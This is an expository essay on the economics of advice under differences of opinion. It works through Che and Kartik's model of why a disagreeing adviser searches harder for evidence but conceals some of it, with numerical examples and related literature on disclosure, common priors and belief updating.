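# How differences of opinion affect what advisers find out and what they reveal

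## The advice problem and the ideas it rests on

People who make decisions often depend on advisers for the facts. Managers depend on employees, political leaders on their cabinets, scientific boards on experts and journal editors on referees. Economists study these relationships as games because the adviser usually cares about the decision too, and can choose how hard to look for facts and how much to reveal. Much of this work assumes that the two sides want different things, but they may also want the same thing and disagree about how the world will turn out.

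Suppose a firm must choose between two technologies for its next product. The chief engineer chooses, and a colleague with time to run tests reports to her. Both want the better technology and neither has a personal stake in which one it is, so they would agree if they knew for certain which was better. She thinks the two are about equally promising, but he expects the first to be better. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) use a similar firm to show how open disagreement can arise among people with a common goal. They ask whether she could benefit from his disagreement even if he is no more able than other engineers and has no easier access to the facts.

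One obvious reason to want an adviser who disagrees with you is that people with different backgrounds bring different ideas. Che and Kartik accept this but set it aside. In their model every possible adviser has the same ability and the same costs, so disagreement can be valuable only through its effect on the adviser's incentives. They find that it makes him search harder and disclose less.

### Terms

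A *prior* is what someone believes about an unknown quantity before seeing new evidence, and a *posterior* is what that person believes afterwards. Economists call the unknown quantity the *state*. An adviser's *opinion* is his prior about the state or, when the model uses numbers, the mean of that prior.

*Hard evidence* is evidence that its holder can withhold but cannot fake, such as a test log, a document or a mathematical proof. The colleague can hide a disappointing log, but he cannot pass it off as a good one, because the chief engineer can read it herself. *Effort* is the work he puts into looking for evidence. It is a burden to him, and she cannot observe it.

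Two people have a *difference of opinion* when their priors differ but they would want the same action if they knew the state. They have a *difference of preference* when they would want different actions even if they both knew the state. For example, if the colleague hoped to run the laboratory that the first technology needs, he might keep pressing for it after the tests had shown it to be the worse choice, and he and the chief engineer would then differ in preference. The two kinds of difference can look alike from outside, since in both cases he argues for the first technology.

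The decision maker does not have to employ the adviser or to have chosen him. She can be a court, an electorate or the scientific public, and her "action" can be just the view she forms. Che and Kartik's opening example is Galileo. To most people in the seventeenth century a moving earth seemed absurd, since a heavy body dropped from a height falls straight down and does not land far to one side. Galileo disagreed, and he found an argument that his audience could check. He described an observer shut inside a smoothly sailing boat, who cannot tell whether the boat is moving.

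### The model

The state, ω, is a real number, and a is the action the decision maker takes. In the engineers' case, ω could be how far the firm should tilt its budget towards the first technology, with zero meaning an even split and negative numbers meaning a tilt towards the second. Both people suffer the same loss, (a − ω)², so an action twice as far from the right one causes four times the loss.

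Each of them has a Normal (bell-shaped) prior about ω with the same variance, σ₀², so neither is surer than the other. Her prior has mean 0, which only sets the origin, and his has mean μ. An adviser with μ = 0 is *like-minded*. Both know both priors, and each knows that the other knows them.

A successful search gives the adviser a signal s, equal to ω plus Normal noise with mean zero and variance σ₁². The two people agree about the noise. They disagree about which technology is better, but not about how good the test is. The game then runs in this order:

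1. The adviser comes to the job with an opinion μ. In one version of the model the decision maker picks him from a range of opinions that includes her own.
2. He chooses p, the probability that his search yields a signal, at a personal cost c(p). He then sees either a signal or nothing. She sees neither his effort nor the result.
3. If he has a signal, he shows it or withholds it. If he has none, he has no choice to make, and he cannot prove that he came back empty-handed.
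4. She takes an action.

The first bit of effort is almost no burden to the adviser, but each further bit is more burdensome than the last, without limit as p nears a ceiling below 1, so he can never make success certain. The decision maker also cannot pay him by results. Che and Kartik defend this restriction by pointing to politicians, lobbyists, scientists and supreme court justices, whose audiences have no contract with them, and to government agencies, which can make little use of incentive pay. The adviser therefore searches because he cares which action the decision maker will take.

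They look for an equilibrium, a pair of plans in which each person does as well as possible given the other's plan and is right about what that plan is. The assumption that each person is right about the other's plan causes some problems later.

### What one signal does to a disagreement

With a squared loss, the best action a is the mean of one's belief. The expected loss equals the variance of the belief plus the squared distance between a and that mean, and only the distance depends on a. So before seeing any evidence, she wants a = 0 and he wants a = μ.

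To find what each wants afterwards, take a person whose prior mean is m. Because the noise averages zero, this person expects the signal to come out at m too. If it comes out at s, the surprise is s − m, and part of the surprise is only noise. The estimate of ω should move by the fraction of the surprise that ω can account for, which is the share of the signal's variance due to uncertainty about ω:

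ρ = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ₁²)

The new mean is m + ρ(s − m), or, with the terms gathered:

ρs + (1 − ρ)m

So ρ is the weight that the signal carries in the updated belief, and the prior keeps the rest. The decision maker, with m = 0, now wants the action ρs. The adviser, with m = μ, wants ρs + (1 − ρ)μ. The gap between them is what Che and Kartik call the *interim bias*:

B = (1 − ρ)μ

Both people give the signal the same weight, so the gap left between their opinions is the same whatever the signal's value, whether the news is good or bad for his side. The gap points the same way as the original disagreement but is smaller, and it vanishes only if the signal is free of noise.

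Suppose σ₀² = σ₁² = 1 and μ = 1, so that ρ is one half. Before the test, she wants 0 and he wants 1. If the signal is 2, she wants 1 and he wants 1.5. If it is −1, she wants −0.5 and he wants 0. Either signal cuts their disagreement from 1 to 0.5. A more precise test, with σ₁² = 1/4, would leave a gap of only 0.2, and a poor one, with σ₁² = 4, would leave 0.8. A second test as good as the first would cut the gap from 0.5 to one third rather than halving it again, because the prior loses weight more slowly as evidence accumulates.

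The case of s = −1 shows why an adviser who shares the decision maker's goal might still keep evidence from her. If he showed her the result, she would move from 0 to −0.5. He has seen the same result and thinks the right action is 0. If she would stay at 0 when he reports nothing, he does better by withholding the result. He does not see this as cheating her, because he thinks she started too low and the result would take her lower still. Whether withholding works depends on what she infers when he reports nothing.

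### Why hard evidence might all come out, and why here it does not

Two papers from 1981 gave a reason to think that withholding information cannot work. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. He may be vague, but he may not lie. If an unlabeled box held any apples, say three, he could have labeled it "at least three" and charged more, so buyers conclude that it is empty. Likewise, they take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. Since buyers assume the lowest number that fits the label, the seller can do no better than to state the true number.

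Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for "games of persuasion", in which a salesman can conceal data about his product but cannot misreport them. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect that he is withholding something, she becomes extremely sceptical, so he discloses everything. Economists call this *unravelling*. The salesman with the best news discloses it to set himself apart, then the one with the next best does the same, until only the one with the worst news might still withhold it.

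The same reasoning would apply to the engineer if his chief knew that he had a result. He prefers higher actions than she does, so he would hide only results that would lead her to choose a lower action than she chooses when he is silent. Knowing this, she would choose a lower action after silence. He would then gain by showing some of the results he had meant to hide, and she would lower her action after silence again. This would continue until he had no results worth hiding.

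The unraveling argument breaks down if the adviser may have found nothing. Ronald Dye studied this possibility in 1985 and Hyun Song Shin in the 1990s, and Che and Kartik refer to Shin when they explain why their own model does not unravel. A slightly altered version of Grossman's apple example shows why the argument fails. In this version, every number of apples from 0 to 100 is equally likely, buyers pay for the number they expect, and there is an even chance that the seller never counted. A seller who has not counted has to leave his box blank. These uncounted boxes hold 50 apples on average, so buyers would undervalue them if they treated every blank box as empty. Buyers will therefore pay something for a blank box, which lets a seller who has counted only a few apples leave his box blank too. In equilibrium, buyers expect a blank box to hold a little over 41 apples. Sellers who count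 41 or fewer say nothing, those who count 42 or more print the number, and about seven in ten blank boxes come from sellers who never counted.

The chief engineer is in the same position as the buyers. Because p stays below 1, an empty report might be honest, so she cannot treat it as proof of the worst. This leaves her colleague some room to hide things.

The full-disclosure result also depends on the receiver having finely graded actions, as Titova and Zhang (2025) point out in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*. A buyer who decides how much to purchase will buy a little more for each improvement in quality, so every seller has a reason to distinguish himself from one whose product is slightly worse. If she can only buy or not buy, a seller of good products may not mind being taken for a somewhat worse one, as long as she buys. Che and Kartik's decision maker can choose any number,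 so in their model full disclosure fails only because the adviser may be ignorant. A firm that had to choose one technology and drop the other would be exposed to both problems.

### Agreeing to disagree

The model depends on the assumption that the chief engineer does not change her beliefs at all, even though she knows that her colleague expects the first technology to win. She treats his opinion as a fact about him, not as evidence about the technologies. Many economists find this assumption odd.

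If the two had started from the same prior, this could not happen. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that people with a common prior must hold equal posteriors once those posteriors are common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. In his illustration, two people know nothing about how a coin is weighted, and each tosses it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they share these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. A disagreement that persists after both sides have declared it must therefore come from something other than what each has privately seen. In Che and Kartik's model it comes from different priors, and the two people "agree to disagree".

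Most models assume that people share a common prior. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz count this assumption among the cornerstones of modern economic analysis. The principle behind it is often named after John Harsanyi, who argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann was less sure. He noted that people who respect each other's opinions do disagree heartily, so his theorem might count against Harsanyi, but he added that each may suspect the other of systematic errors in reasoning. In his 1995 article *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris asked why economists let each person have their own utility function but resist letting them have their own probabilities. Che and Kartik similarly argue that people may simply have different priors, as they have different tastes, or may read the same public information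 differently for psychological or cultural reasons. They cite the public arguments over global warming and over how to protect a country from terrorism, and they think open disagreement is sometimes more plausible than a clash of fundamental preferences. The two people in their model differ in only one number, which eases the fair worry that a modeller who can choose priors at will can explain anything.

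In *Learning to Play Bayesian Games*, Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (2002; journal version 2004) raise a more technical objection, to routinely pairing different priors with the standard equilibrium concept. In an equilibrium each player is right about the other's plan, and the usual explanation is that players have learned it from long experience. But experience rich enough to teach someone how others behave tends also to teach how often each state occurs. To learn how often her colleague hides a bad result, the chief engineer would have to see, over many projects, what he had found and what he had shown her. From the same record, both would learn how often the first kind of technology wins, and their difference of opinion would gradually disappear. If players see everything that happened in each round, only equilibria with a common prior can last. If they see less, different priors can persist,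 but so can many patterns of play that are not equilibria. Dekel and colleagues do not defend common priors as such, and they think that some situations call for models without them. Players might instead reach an equilibrium by reasoning, but Dekel and colleagues consider this a weak justification because the players would have to know and compute so much.

Che and Kartik concede that the difficulty is real and give two replies. First, many of their main points still hold if everyone sees the outcome of the search. The adviser then has nothing to hide, and he needs no experience to predict what the decision maker will do. He only has to assume that she will choose what is best by her own beliefs, which is ρs after a signal and 0 without one. Second, their account of what an adviser withholds, and of how this affects his effort, applies equally to two people with the same prior and different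 preferences, a case where the objection does not arise. The replies do not quite cover an adviser who has a different opinion and also searches in private, which is the case the paper is mainly about. In that case, the two people have to reach the equilibrium by reasoning, or through experience that taught them each other's habits without settling which of them was right about the world.

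## Why an adviser who disagrees looks harder for evidence

Suppose the chief engineer can see what her colleague's search turned up, but not how hard he worked. If he finds nothing, she knows that he is not hiding anything. In this public version of the search, he has no choice about what to reveal, so his opinion can affect what she learns only through his effort, which depends on how much finding a result is worth to him.

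### What a signal is worth to the adviser

If the search fails, she chooses 0, and he expects a loss of

σ₀² + μ²

If the search succeeds, her action differs from the one he wants by the interim bias B. Write σ̃² for the variance left after a signal:

σ̃² = σ₀²σ₁² / (σ₀² + σ₁²) = (1 − ρ)σ₀²

His expected loss is then σ̃² + B². It is the same for every value of s, so he can work it out before he starts looking. Subtracting it from his loss without a signal gives his gain from a signal:

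(σ₀² − σ̃²) + (μ² − B²)

Che and Kartik call the first bracket uncertainty reduction and the second persuasion. Every adviser gains equally from reducing uncertainty, but only one who disagrees gains from persuasion. Without a signal, he thinks her action is wrong by μ on average, and with one, by only B. This gives him an extra reason to search, called the *persuasion motive*. He has this motive only because he wants her to take the right action and thinks evidence will bring her closer to it.

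Since B = (1 − ρ)μ, the persuasion part also equals (2ρ − ρ²)μ². An adviser who disagrees twice as much therefore has four times as much to gain from persuasion. Even a poor test benefits him considerably. A test with ρ = 0.2 closes only a fifth of the gap between the two opinions, but it removes 36% of the loss from that gap, because the loss is proportional to the square of the gap.

### How hard he looks

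The adviser chooses p to make p times his gain, minus the cost c(p), as large as possible. He adds effort until a little more would cost him as much as he expects it to bring. Che and Kartik use the cost function c(p) = p²/(1 − p) in a numerical example elsewhere in their paper. With this function the ceiling on p is 1 itself, though he never reaches it. The cost of raising p slightly is 1/(1 − p)² − 1 per unit, and setting this equal to the gain gives

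p = 1 − 1/√(1 + gain)

With σ₀² = σ₁² = 1, as in the earlier example, a signal cuts the variance from 1 to 0.5. Advisers with different opinions then choose as follows:

| Adviser's opinion μ | Gain from less uncertainty | Gain from persuasion | Total gain | Chance of a signal p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.33 |
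| 2 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 0.53 |

A like-minded adviser finds a signal less than one time in five, while an adviser who disagrees by μ = 1 finds one a third of the time. A small disagreement makes little difference to effort because the gain from persuasion depends on μ².

The adviser knows that a signal may backfire. With μ = 1, any result between −2 and 0 leaves the decision maker's action further from the one he would then want than if she had stayed at 0. If he finds a signal, he thinks it has about a 22% chance of falling in that range, while she thinks the chance is about 42%. In the public version he has to accept such results, but he still searches because he expects to gain on average.

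### Why each side expects the evidence to favour it

With μ = 1, he expects the signal to be 1, which would move her estimate from 0 to 0.5 and leave his at 1. She expects the signal to be 0, which would leave her estimate at 0 and move his from 1 to 0.5. Each therefore expects the evidence to move the other's estimate closer to their own.

Each person knows that a signal will almost certainly shift their own estimate, but thinks that the possible rises and falls balance out on average. Anyone who expected the signal to raise their estimate on average should raise it now, before seeing the signal.

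These forecasts are consistent because the two people agree about how each possible result would change each of their estimates. They disagree only about which results are likely, as they did at the start. Similarly, two people who have bet on opposite sides of a match can both look forward to it, though both know only one will win.

The decision maker therefore thinks her adviser makes the extra effort because he is mistaken. She believes a signal would cut her expected loss from 1 to 0.5, so it is worth 0.5 to her, while he works as if it were worth 1.25. Unlike him, she does not expect the signal to move her towards his view, but she can still gain from his search.

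### The general theorem

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021), in *Information Validates the Prior*, go beyond the Normal model and prove a more general result about what one person expects evidence to do to another's beliefs. Suppose an adviser and a decision maker know each other's priors and agree about how a test works, and the adviser's prior mean is higher. Under the conditions below, he expects a test to raise her mean towards his own but not past it, and he expects a more informative test to raise it further. She expects the test to lower his mean towards hers in the same way.

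A yes-or-no question makes this easier to see. Suppose the colleague gives the first technology an 80% chance of being the better one, and the chief engineer now gives it only a 20% chance. They can run a test that picks the better technology 75% of the time. If the test favours the first technology, her belief rises from 0.20 to 0.43. If it favours the second, her belief falls to 0.08. He thinks there is a 65% chance that the test will favour the first technology, so his forecast of her belief is

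0.65 × 0.43 + 0.35 × 0.08 ≈ 0.31

She gives that result only a 35% chance, and her forecast of her own belief is still 0.20. The table repeats the calculation for tests of different accuracy. Each person's forecast of their own belief stays at 0.80 or 0.20.

| How often the test is right | His forecast of her belief | Her forecast of his belief |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (worthless) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 0.31 | 0.69 |
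| 90% | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.20 |

A perfect test would leave the decision maker certain of one technology or the other. The adviser thinks there is an 80% chance that she would end up certain of the first, so on average he expects her to put 80% on it, the same as his own prior.

*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019), an earlier version of the work, gives a short proof for two states. In the example, his odds on the first technology are 4 to 1 and hers are 1 to 4, so his are 16 times hers. Any test result multiplies both sets of odds by the same factor, so his remain 16 times hers. Her belief is therefore a fixed function of his, and the graph of that function bends upwards. His belief averages 0.80 whatever the test, but a better test spreads it more widely. Because the graph bends upwards, a wider spread in his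 belief raises the average of hers, so his forecast of her belief rises with the quality of the test.

The theorem matters for effort because an adviser who expects a test to persuade the decision-maker values the test more. Suppose the chief engineer sets the first technology's share of the budget equal to her belief that it is better. She and her adviser each lose the squared difference between that share and the right one, which is 1 if the first technology is better and 0 if it is not. The 75% test is then worth about 0.03 to an adviser who shares her belief of 0.20, and about 0.14 to the colleague whose belief is 0.80.

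### When the theorem holds

Kartik and colleagues need two conditions. First, for any two states, the person whose prior has the higher mean must give the higher state at least as high odds against the lower one as the other person does. Second, there must be a way to rank the test's results so that a higher result never shifts the odds towards a lower state. Both conditions always hold when there are only two states. They call one test "more informative" than another if someone who doesn't know the state could reproduce the second test's results by adding noise to the first test's results.

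The condition on tests rules out some realistic cases. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Online Appendix to Information Validates the Prior*, give an example with three states. Suppose that the right delay before a product launch is one, two or three months. The adviser is sure that it is one month, while the decision maker thinks that two and three are equally likely, so her average estimate is 2.5 months. The only available test reveals whether the answer is two months. The adviser expects the test to rule out two, which would move her estimate to three, further from his, even though she would read the result correctly. The same thing happens if each of them gives a small probability to the delays they rule out here. An adviser in this position might prefer not to run the test, since disagreement gives him a reason to look for evidence only if he expects it to move her toward his view.

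A single result can also widen a disagreement. Suppose one person starts at 0.5 and the other at 0.1, and the 75% test favours the first technology. Their beliefs rise to 0.75 and 0.25, so the gap grows from 0.4 to 0.5. The opposite result would have shrunk it to about 0.21. On average, both people expect the gap to shrink. Kartik and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, both people always expect this if the gap is measured as the distance between the two means.

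The theorem holds however the two people came to disagree, so it also applies in models where they start with a common prior and then learn different things. Kartik and colleagues use it to study a seller who knows something about his product's quality and can pay for a public test. The market expects the better sellers to take the test, so it thinks better of anyone who does, even before seeing the result. The seller who is only just willing to take it knows that his product is worse than those of most sellers who are tested. He expects the result to lower the market's opinion, and a more informative test to lower it further, so fewer sellers take a test when it is more informative. Like the disagreeing engineer, this seller expects evidence to move the other side's opinion toward his own, but he avoids it because he knows that the market overrates his product.

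All of this assumes that people forecast each other's beliefs correctly. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) applies the theorem to rival sources of evidence and cites an experimental test of it by Agranov and Detkova (2025).

### Earlier uses of the idea

Economists had noticed this expectation before Che and Kartik tied it to the choice of an adviser. Yildiz, in *Waiting to Persuade* (2004), used it to explain why bargainers delay agreement. In his model, two people try to divide a dollar, and at each date chance decides which of them may propose a split. The right to propose gives bargaining power, and each person expects to get it more often than the other expects him to. Both learn from seeing who gets to propose, and each holds out because he expects the other to learn how strong his position is and then accept his terms.

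Yildiz proves that the two people reach agreement on a date that both could have predicted at the start. If they are patient enough, the delay can be arbitrarily long. Optimism alone does not cause the delay. When both hold their beliefs so firmly that events will hardly change them, they agree at once, since neither has much hope of changing the other's mind. When they do wait, they settle once learning has slowed down, long before their disagreement has become negligible. So they wait more because each hopes to persuade the other than because their disagreement is large.

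In Yildiz's model, the bargainers wait for evidence to arrive over time instead of searching for it, and the delay is wasteful even by their own optimistic beliefs. In Che and Kartik's model, the same hope of persuading the other side leads the adviser to produce evidence that the decision maker can use. Whether the desire to persuade does any good therefore depends on how people can act on it.

Eric Van den Steen came closer to the advice problem in a 2004 working paper, *The Costs and Benefits of Homogeneity*. Che and Kartik, who learned of it after finishing their first draft, acknowledge that he had already noted the persuasion effect. In his model, signals and decisions each had only two possible values, and he went on to study how several people coordinate their actions. He did not examine what happens when only the adviser sees the result, so he did not compare the extra effort that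 disagreement produces with the evidence it leads the adviser to hide, as Che and Kartik do.

In *Culture Clash*, Van den Steen (2010) theorizes that shared beliefs within a firm lead to more delegation and communication, less monitoring, and more effort in carrying out decisions, but also to less experimentation and less collection of information. An employee who agrees with his manager may work harder on the project she has chosen but do less to check whether she chose well.

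### When effort buys a better test

So far the adviser's effort has raised his chance of getting a signal of fixed quality. In many jobs he is certain to find something, and his effort determines how good it is. Che and Kartik argue informally that the persuasion motive survives in this case, provided that the decision maker can see how precise the evidence is. For a public search, the formulas above confirm this. A signal with weight ρ is worth

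ρσ₀² + (2ρ − ρ²)μ²

to the adviser. Raising ρ slightly adds σ₀² + 2(1 − ρ)μ² per unit. The second term is positive for any adviser who disagrees, as long as the signal is not already perfect, and it grows with the disagreement. So he gains more than a like-minded adviser from each improvement in the evidence. The term shrinks as ρ approaches 1, because a very precise signal leaves little disagreement to remove.

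For example, if σ₀² is still 1 and a signal of weight ρ costs the adviser ρ²/(1 − ρ), a like-minded adviser chooses ρ ≈ 0.29 and an adviser with μ = 1 chooses ρ ≈ 0.43. The signal's error variance is about 2.4 for the like-minded adviser and 1.3 for the one who disagrees.

The result depends heavily on the decision maker being able to see how precise the signal is. If she cannot, she gives it the weight r that she thinks it deserves, however careful the adviser was. He expects the signal to average μ, so he expects her action to average rμ however careful his test is. More care would make her action less erratic but would not move it closer to his opinion on average. Every adviser benefits equally from a less erratic action, so the one who disagrees has no extra reason to improve the test. The persuasion motive works here only if the colleague can show the chief engineer how good his test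 was as well as what it found, for instance with a log of the number of trials and their conditions.

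## What a disagreeing adviser hides, and how silence is read

Now suppose only the colleague sees what his search found. The chief engineer cannot tell an empty search from a hidden result, so she has to respond to both the same way. Below, *silence* means either case.

Che and Kartik solve this stage in two steps. They first fix the action the decision maker takes after silence and work out which signals the adviser would hide. They then ask what she should conclude from silence if he hides those signals. As before, μ is positive, so he wants a higher action than she does. If μ is negative, the same results hold with the signs reversed.

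### Which signals he hides

Write a for the action she takes after silence. If he shows her a signal s, her action ρs is too low for him by B. If he hides the signal, she takes a instead, and he prefers this whenever a is less than B away from ρs + B. That happens when ρs lies between a − 2B and a, so he hides every signal from

a/ρ − 2B/ρ to a/ρ

and shows the rest.

In the running example, with μ = 1 and both ρ and B equal to one half, suppose for the moment that she stays at 0 after silence. He then hides any signal between −2 and 0, which he had to accept her seeing when the search was public. He shows a signal of 1, because it would move her up to 0.5, and hides the signal of −1 from the earlier example.

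A signal of −3 is much worse news for his side, yet he shows it, because he wants her to take the right action and the signal has moved his own estimate of that action to −1. If he hid it, she would stay at 0, which he now thinks is too high by 1. If he shows it, she moves to −1.5, which he thinks is too low by only 0.5. He hides results that are moderately against his opinion, because they would move her further down than he thinks they should without changing his own mind enough to make that better than leaving her at 0.

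An adviser who only wanted to push her estimate up would behave differently. Kartik and colleagues find that such an adviser shows every signal above some threshold and hides every signal below it. A salesman for the first technology would certainly hide the −3.

The hidden range has a width of 2B/ρ = 2μσ₁²/σ₀², so it grows in proportion to the disagreement and to the noise in the test. The width is 2 in the example. It would be 0.5 with the precise test from earlier (σ₁² = 1/4) and 8 with the poor one (σ₁² = 4).

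### What she concludes from silence

After silence, the decision maker has to allow for two possibilities. If the search was empty, she has learned nothing and her best action is 0. If he is hiding a signal, her best action is ρ times the average hidden signal. Let H be the chance, by her own prior, that a signal falls in the hidden range, and let m be the average of the signals in that range. Then

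a = ρm × pH / (pH + 1 − p)

The fraction is the probability that a silent adviser is hiding a signal. She cannot see his effort, so p here is the effort she expects from him.

Suppose she expects p = 0.36 and thinks that he hides everything between −2 and 0. She thinks a signal has a 42% chance of falling in that range, and such signals average about −0.85. When he is silent, he is therefore hiding a signal about 19% of the time, and her best action is about −0.08 rather than 0.

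But if she moves to −0.08, he hides the signals between −2.16 and −0.16 instead, and her best action after silence falls to −0.090. After one more round of adjustment, it settles at −0.091. He then hides the signals between −2.18 and −0.18, and neither of them can do better given what the other does. He now shows a slightly disappointing signal such as −0.1, because it would take her only to −0.05 and silence would take her lower.

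### How disagreement and effort change the result

Che and Kartik's first proposition is that for any given B and p, exactly one pair of plans fits together in this way. If B is zero, the adviser hides nothing and she stays at 0 after silence. If B is positive, a larger B or a larger p lowers her action after silence and both ends of the hidden range.

When B is larger, he is willing to hide worse news, so the hidden range extends further down. In response, she lowers her action after silence, which shifts the whole range down. If p stays at 0.36 while μ rises from 1 to 2, her action after silence falls from −0.09 to −0.13 and the hidden range becomes −4.25 to −0.25.

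A larger p makes it likelier that silence conceals something. The table holds μ at 1 and sets p by hand.

| Chance of a signal p | Action after silence | Signals he hides | Her estimate of the share of signals he hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | −0.09 | −2.18 to −0.18 | 39% |
| 0.60 | −0.20 | −2.40 to −0.40 | 34% |
| 0.90 | −0.59 | −3.17 to −1.17 | 19% |

The hidden range stays the same width but moves towards values that both people consider unlikely, so the adviser hides a smaller share of what he finds. As p approaches 1, that share falls towards zero. The limit is the full disclosure that Grossman and Milgrom found for a sender who certainly has the facts.

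### The prejudice effect

In the example, the adviser starts out thinking the right action is 1, and the decision maker thinks it is 0. When he reports no evidence, she chooses −0.09, moving further from his opinion. Che and Kartik call this the *prejudicial effect*, or rational "prejudice".

The decision maker is only drawing the correct inference from silence, although the word suggests hostility. In equilibrium, her colleague is concealing a signal in about 18% of silences. The concealed signals average about −1 and would justify an action of −0.5, so her best response to silence, given her beliefs, is 18% of −0.5, or −0.09. She does not doubt his competence, and she takes every signal he shows her at face value. She would treat anyone with his opinion and opportunities the same way.

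This is still hard on an adviser who really found nothing, as happens in the other 82% of silences. He also thinks she goes too far, because by his prior only 19% of signals fall in the hidden range and about one silence in ten conceals anything.

Che and Kartik apply the idea to unorthodox science. They argue that a scientific establishment is right to dismiss a maverick's theory until he has rigorous proof, partly because he may be withholding contrary evidence. On this view, the public could have been rational to accept Galileo's ideas slowly. Experiments can test whether real audiences interpret silence this carefully.

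### Why private search is more intense

The prejudice effect gives the adviser another reason to search. With public search, an empty search left her at 0, and he expected a loss of σ₀² + μ². Now it leaves her at a, and he expects a loss of

σ₀² + (μ − a)² = σ₀² + μ² + a² − 2aμ

The adviser's loss from finding no signal is therefore larger than before by a² − 2aμ. This amount is always positive because a and μ have opposite signs, and in the example it is about 0.19. He avoids this extra loss if he finds a signal he is willing to show, so a signal is now worth more to him.

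He also gains a little from being able to hide a signal he dislikes. The table compares his gain from a signal under the two kinds of search, with the same cost of effort as before.

| | Public search | Private search |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from less uncertainty | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gain from persuasion | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gain from avoiding prejudice | 0 | 0.19 |
| Gain from being able to hide a signal | 0 | 0.03 |
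| Total gain | 1.25 | 1.47 |
| Chance of a signal p | 0.33 | 0.36 |

Che and Kartik prove that a larger difference of opinion leads to more effort in the private version too. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) describes a similar result by Henry (2009), in which a researcher working in secret may do extra research to counter the suspicion that he is disclosing selectively.

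The adviser's extra effort does not make up for what he hides from the decision maker. In the example, privacy raises his chance of finding a signal from 33% to 36%, but by her estimate it lowers her chance of seeing one from 33% to 22%. Her expected loss rises from 0.83 to 0.86.

The adviser's expected loss, counting his effort, also rises, from 1.75 to 1.86. Being able to hide a signal helps him only slightly, and it hurts him every time he finds nothing. He would commit in advance to showing everything if he could, for instance by letting the test rig send its results straight to the chief engineer. A promise would not be enough, because he would want to break it as soon as he saw a signal of −1.

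### More than one equilibrium

For a given p, the two plans fit together in only one way, but several values of p may be possible in equilibrium. The more work the decision maker expects from the adviser, the more harshly she reads silence, and a harsher reading gives him more reason to work, so either a high or a low expectation might turn out to be correct. When there are several equilibria, Che and Kartik use the one with the most effort. They prove that there is only one equilibrium if the difference of opinion is small enough, and the example with μ = 1 also has only one.

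This adds to the difficulty that Dekel and colleagues raised. If the two engineers have to reach an equilibrium by reasoning, they cannot work out from reasoning alone which of several equilibria they are in.

Multiple equilibria can also arise when the two people differ in how sure they are. So far, their priors have had the same variance. *Disliking to disagree* (Khalmetski, Le Quement and Hoffmann, 2026) lets the variances differ and holds the chance of a signal fixed. If the adviser is no surer of his opinion than the decision maker is of hers, there is one equilibrium, and he hides a middle range of signals as before. If their priors also have the same mean, he hides nothing. When he is less sure than she is, any signal moves his estimate further than hers, and he shows it so that her estimate moves towards his.

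If the adviser is more confident than the decision maker, there can be several equilibria even at a fixed p. Khalmetski and colleagues give an example in which he has a 90% chance of a signal, the prior means are 0 for her and 0.2 for him, and he is far more confident than she is. In one equilibrium he hides signals between −3.51 and −1.23, and in another he hides only those between −0.41 and −0.04. A slightly larger difference of opinion narrows the hidden range in the first equilibrium and widens it in the second. So we can't tell from the theory alone whether more disagreement means more hiding when a confident adviser reports to an unsure decision maker.

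What an adviser hides also depends on what he cares about. Khalmetski and colleagues compare Che and Kartik's adviser, who wants the decision maker to choose well, with one who wants her to think that they agree. When the two are not equally sure, one signal would bring their estimates together, and signals further from it leave them further apart. An adviser who dislikes visible disagreement shows the signals near that point and hides the extreme ones, while Che and Kartik's adviser does the reverse. Someone who wants to stay on good terms with his chief may therefore hide results that he would show her if he wanted her to choose well.

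### When freedom to hide leads to more disclosure

*Investment in Concealable Information* (Xu and Suen, 2012) shows that punishing an adviser for hiding evidence can backfire. In its model, the adviser and the decision maker both start out giving a statement a 50% chance of being true. The decision maker sets her action equal to the probability she gives the statement, and the adviser wants that action to be as high as possible whether or not the statement is true. He finds evidence with probability x, at a cost that rises with x. The evidence points the right way with a probability γ above one half. He can hide unfavourable evidence, but doing so lowers his payoff by θ, which might stand for a fine, a loss of reputation if someone finds out, or discomfort at being dishonest.

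If the adviser had to show everything he found, he would not search. Good and bad evidence are equally likely, so he would expect the belief of the person he advises to stay at one half on average, and he would gain nothing for his effort. He searches only because he may be able to hide bad news, and because she reads silence sceptically if she expects him to have evidence.

A higher θ always reduces his search. If the cost of searching rises with the square of x, a higher θ also makes him hide a larger share of the bad evidence he finds, and the decision maker is worse off. For example, if the search cost is 0.125x² and evidence is right 90% of the time, then at a θ of 0.15 he always finds evidence and always shows it, and her expected loss is 0.09. At a θ of 0.25, he finds evidence only 60% of the time and hides 80% of the bad evidence, and her expected loss doubles to about 0.18. With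 no evidence, her expected loss would be 0.25.

To see why, suppose an adviser has found bad evidence and is undecided about hiding it. Showing it lowers her belief to 0.10. Hiding it must be worth the same to him, so her belief after silence must be 0.10 plus the penalty θ, which is 0.25 with the lower penalty and 0.35 with the higher one. Finding evidence still gives him one half on average, before the cost of searching, so the higher penalty cuts his gain from finding it from 0.25 to 0.15, and he searches less. She then has more reason to think that a silent adviser found nothing, so he gains more by hiding bad evidence, and this outweighs the larger penalty.

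Whether a higher penalty makes the adviser hide more depends on how steeply the cost of searching rises. If it rises very steeply around the level of search he has chosen, a higher penalty hardly changes how much he searches, and he may hide less, as one would expect. Xu and Suen also extend the model to two advisers, where a penalty still reduces search but its effect on hiding is uncertain.

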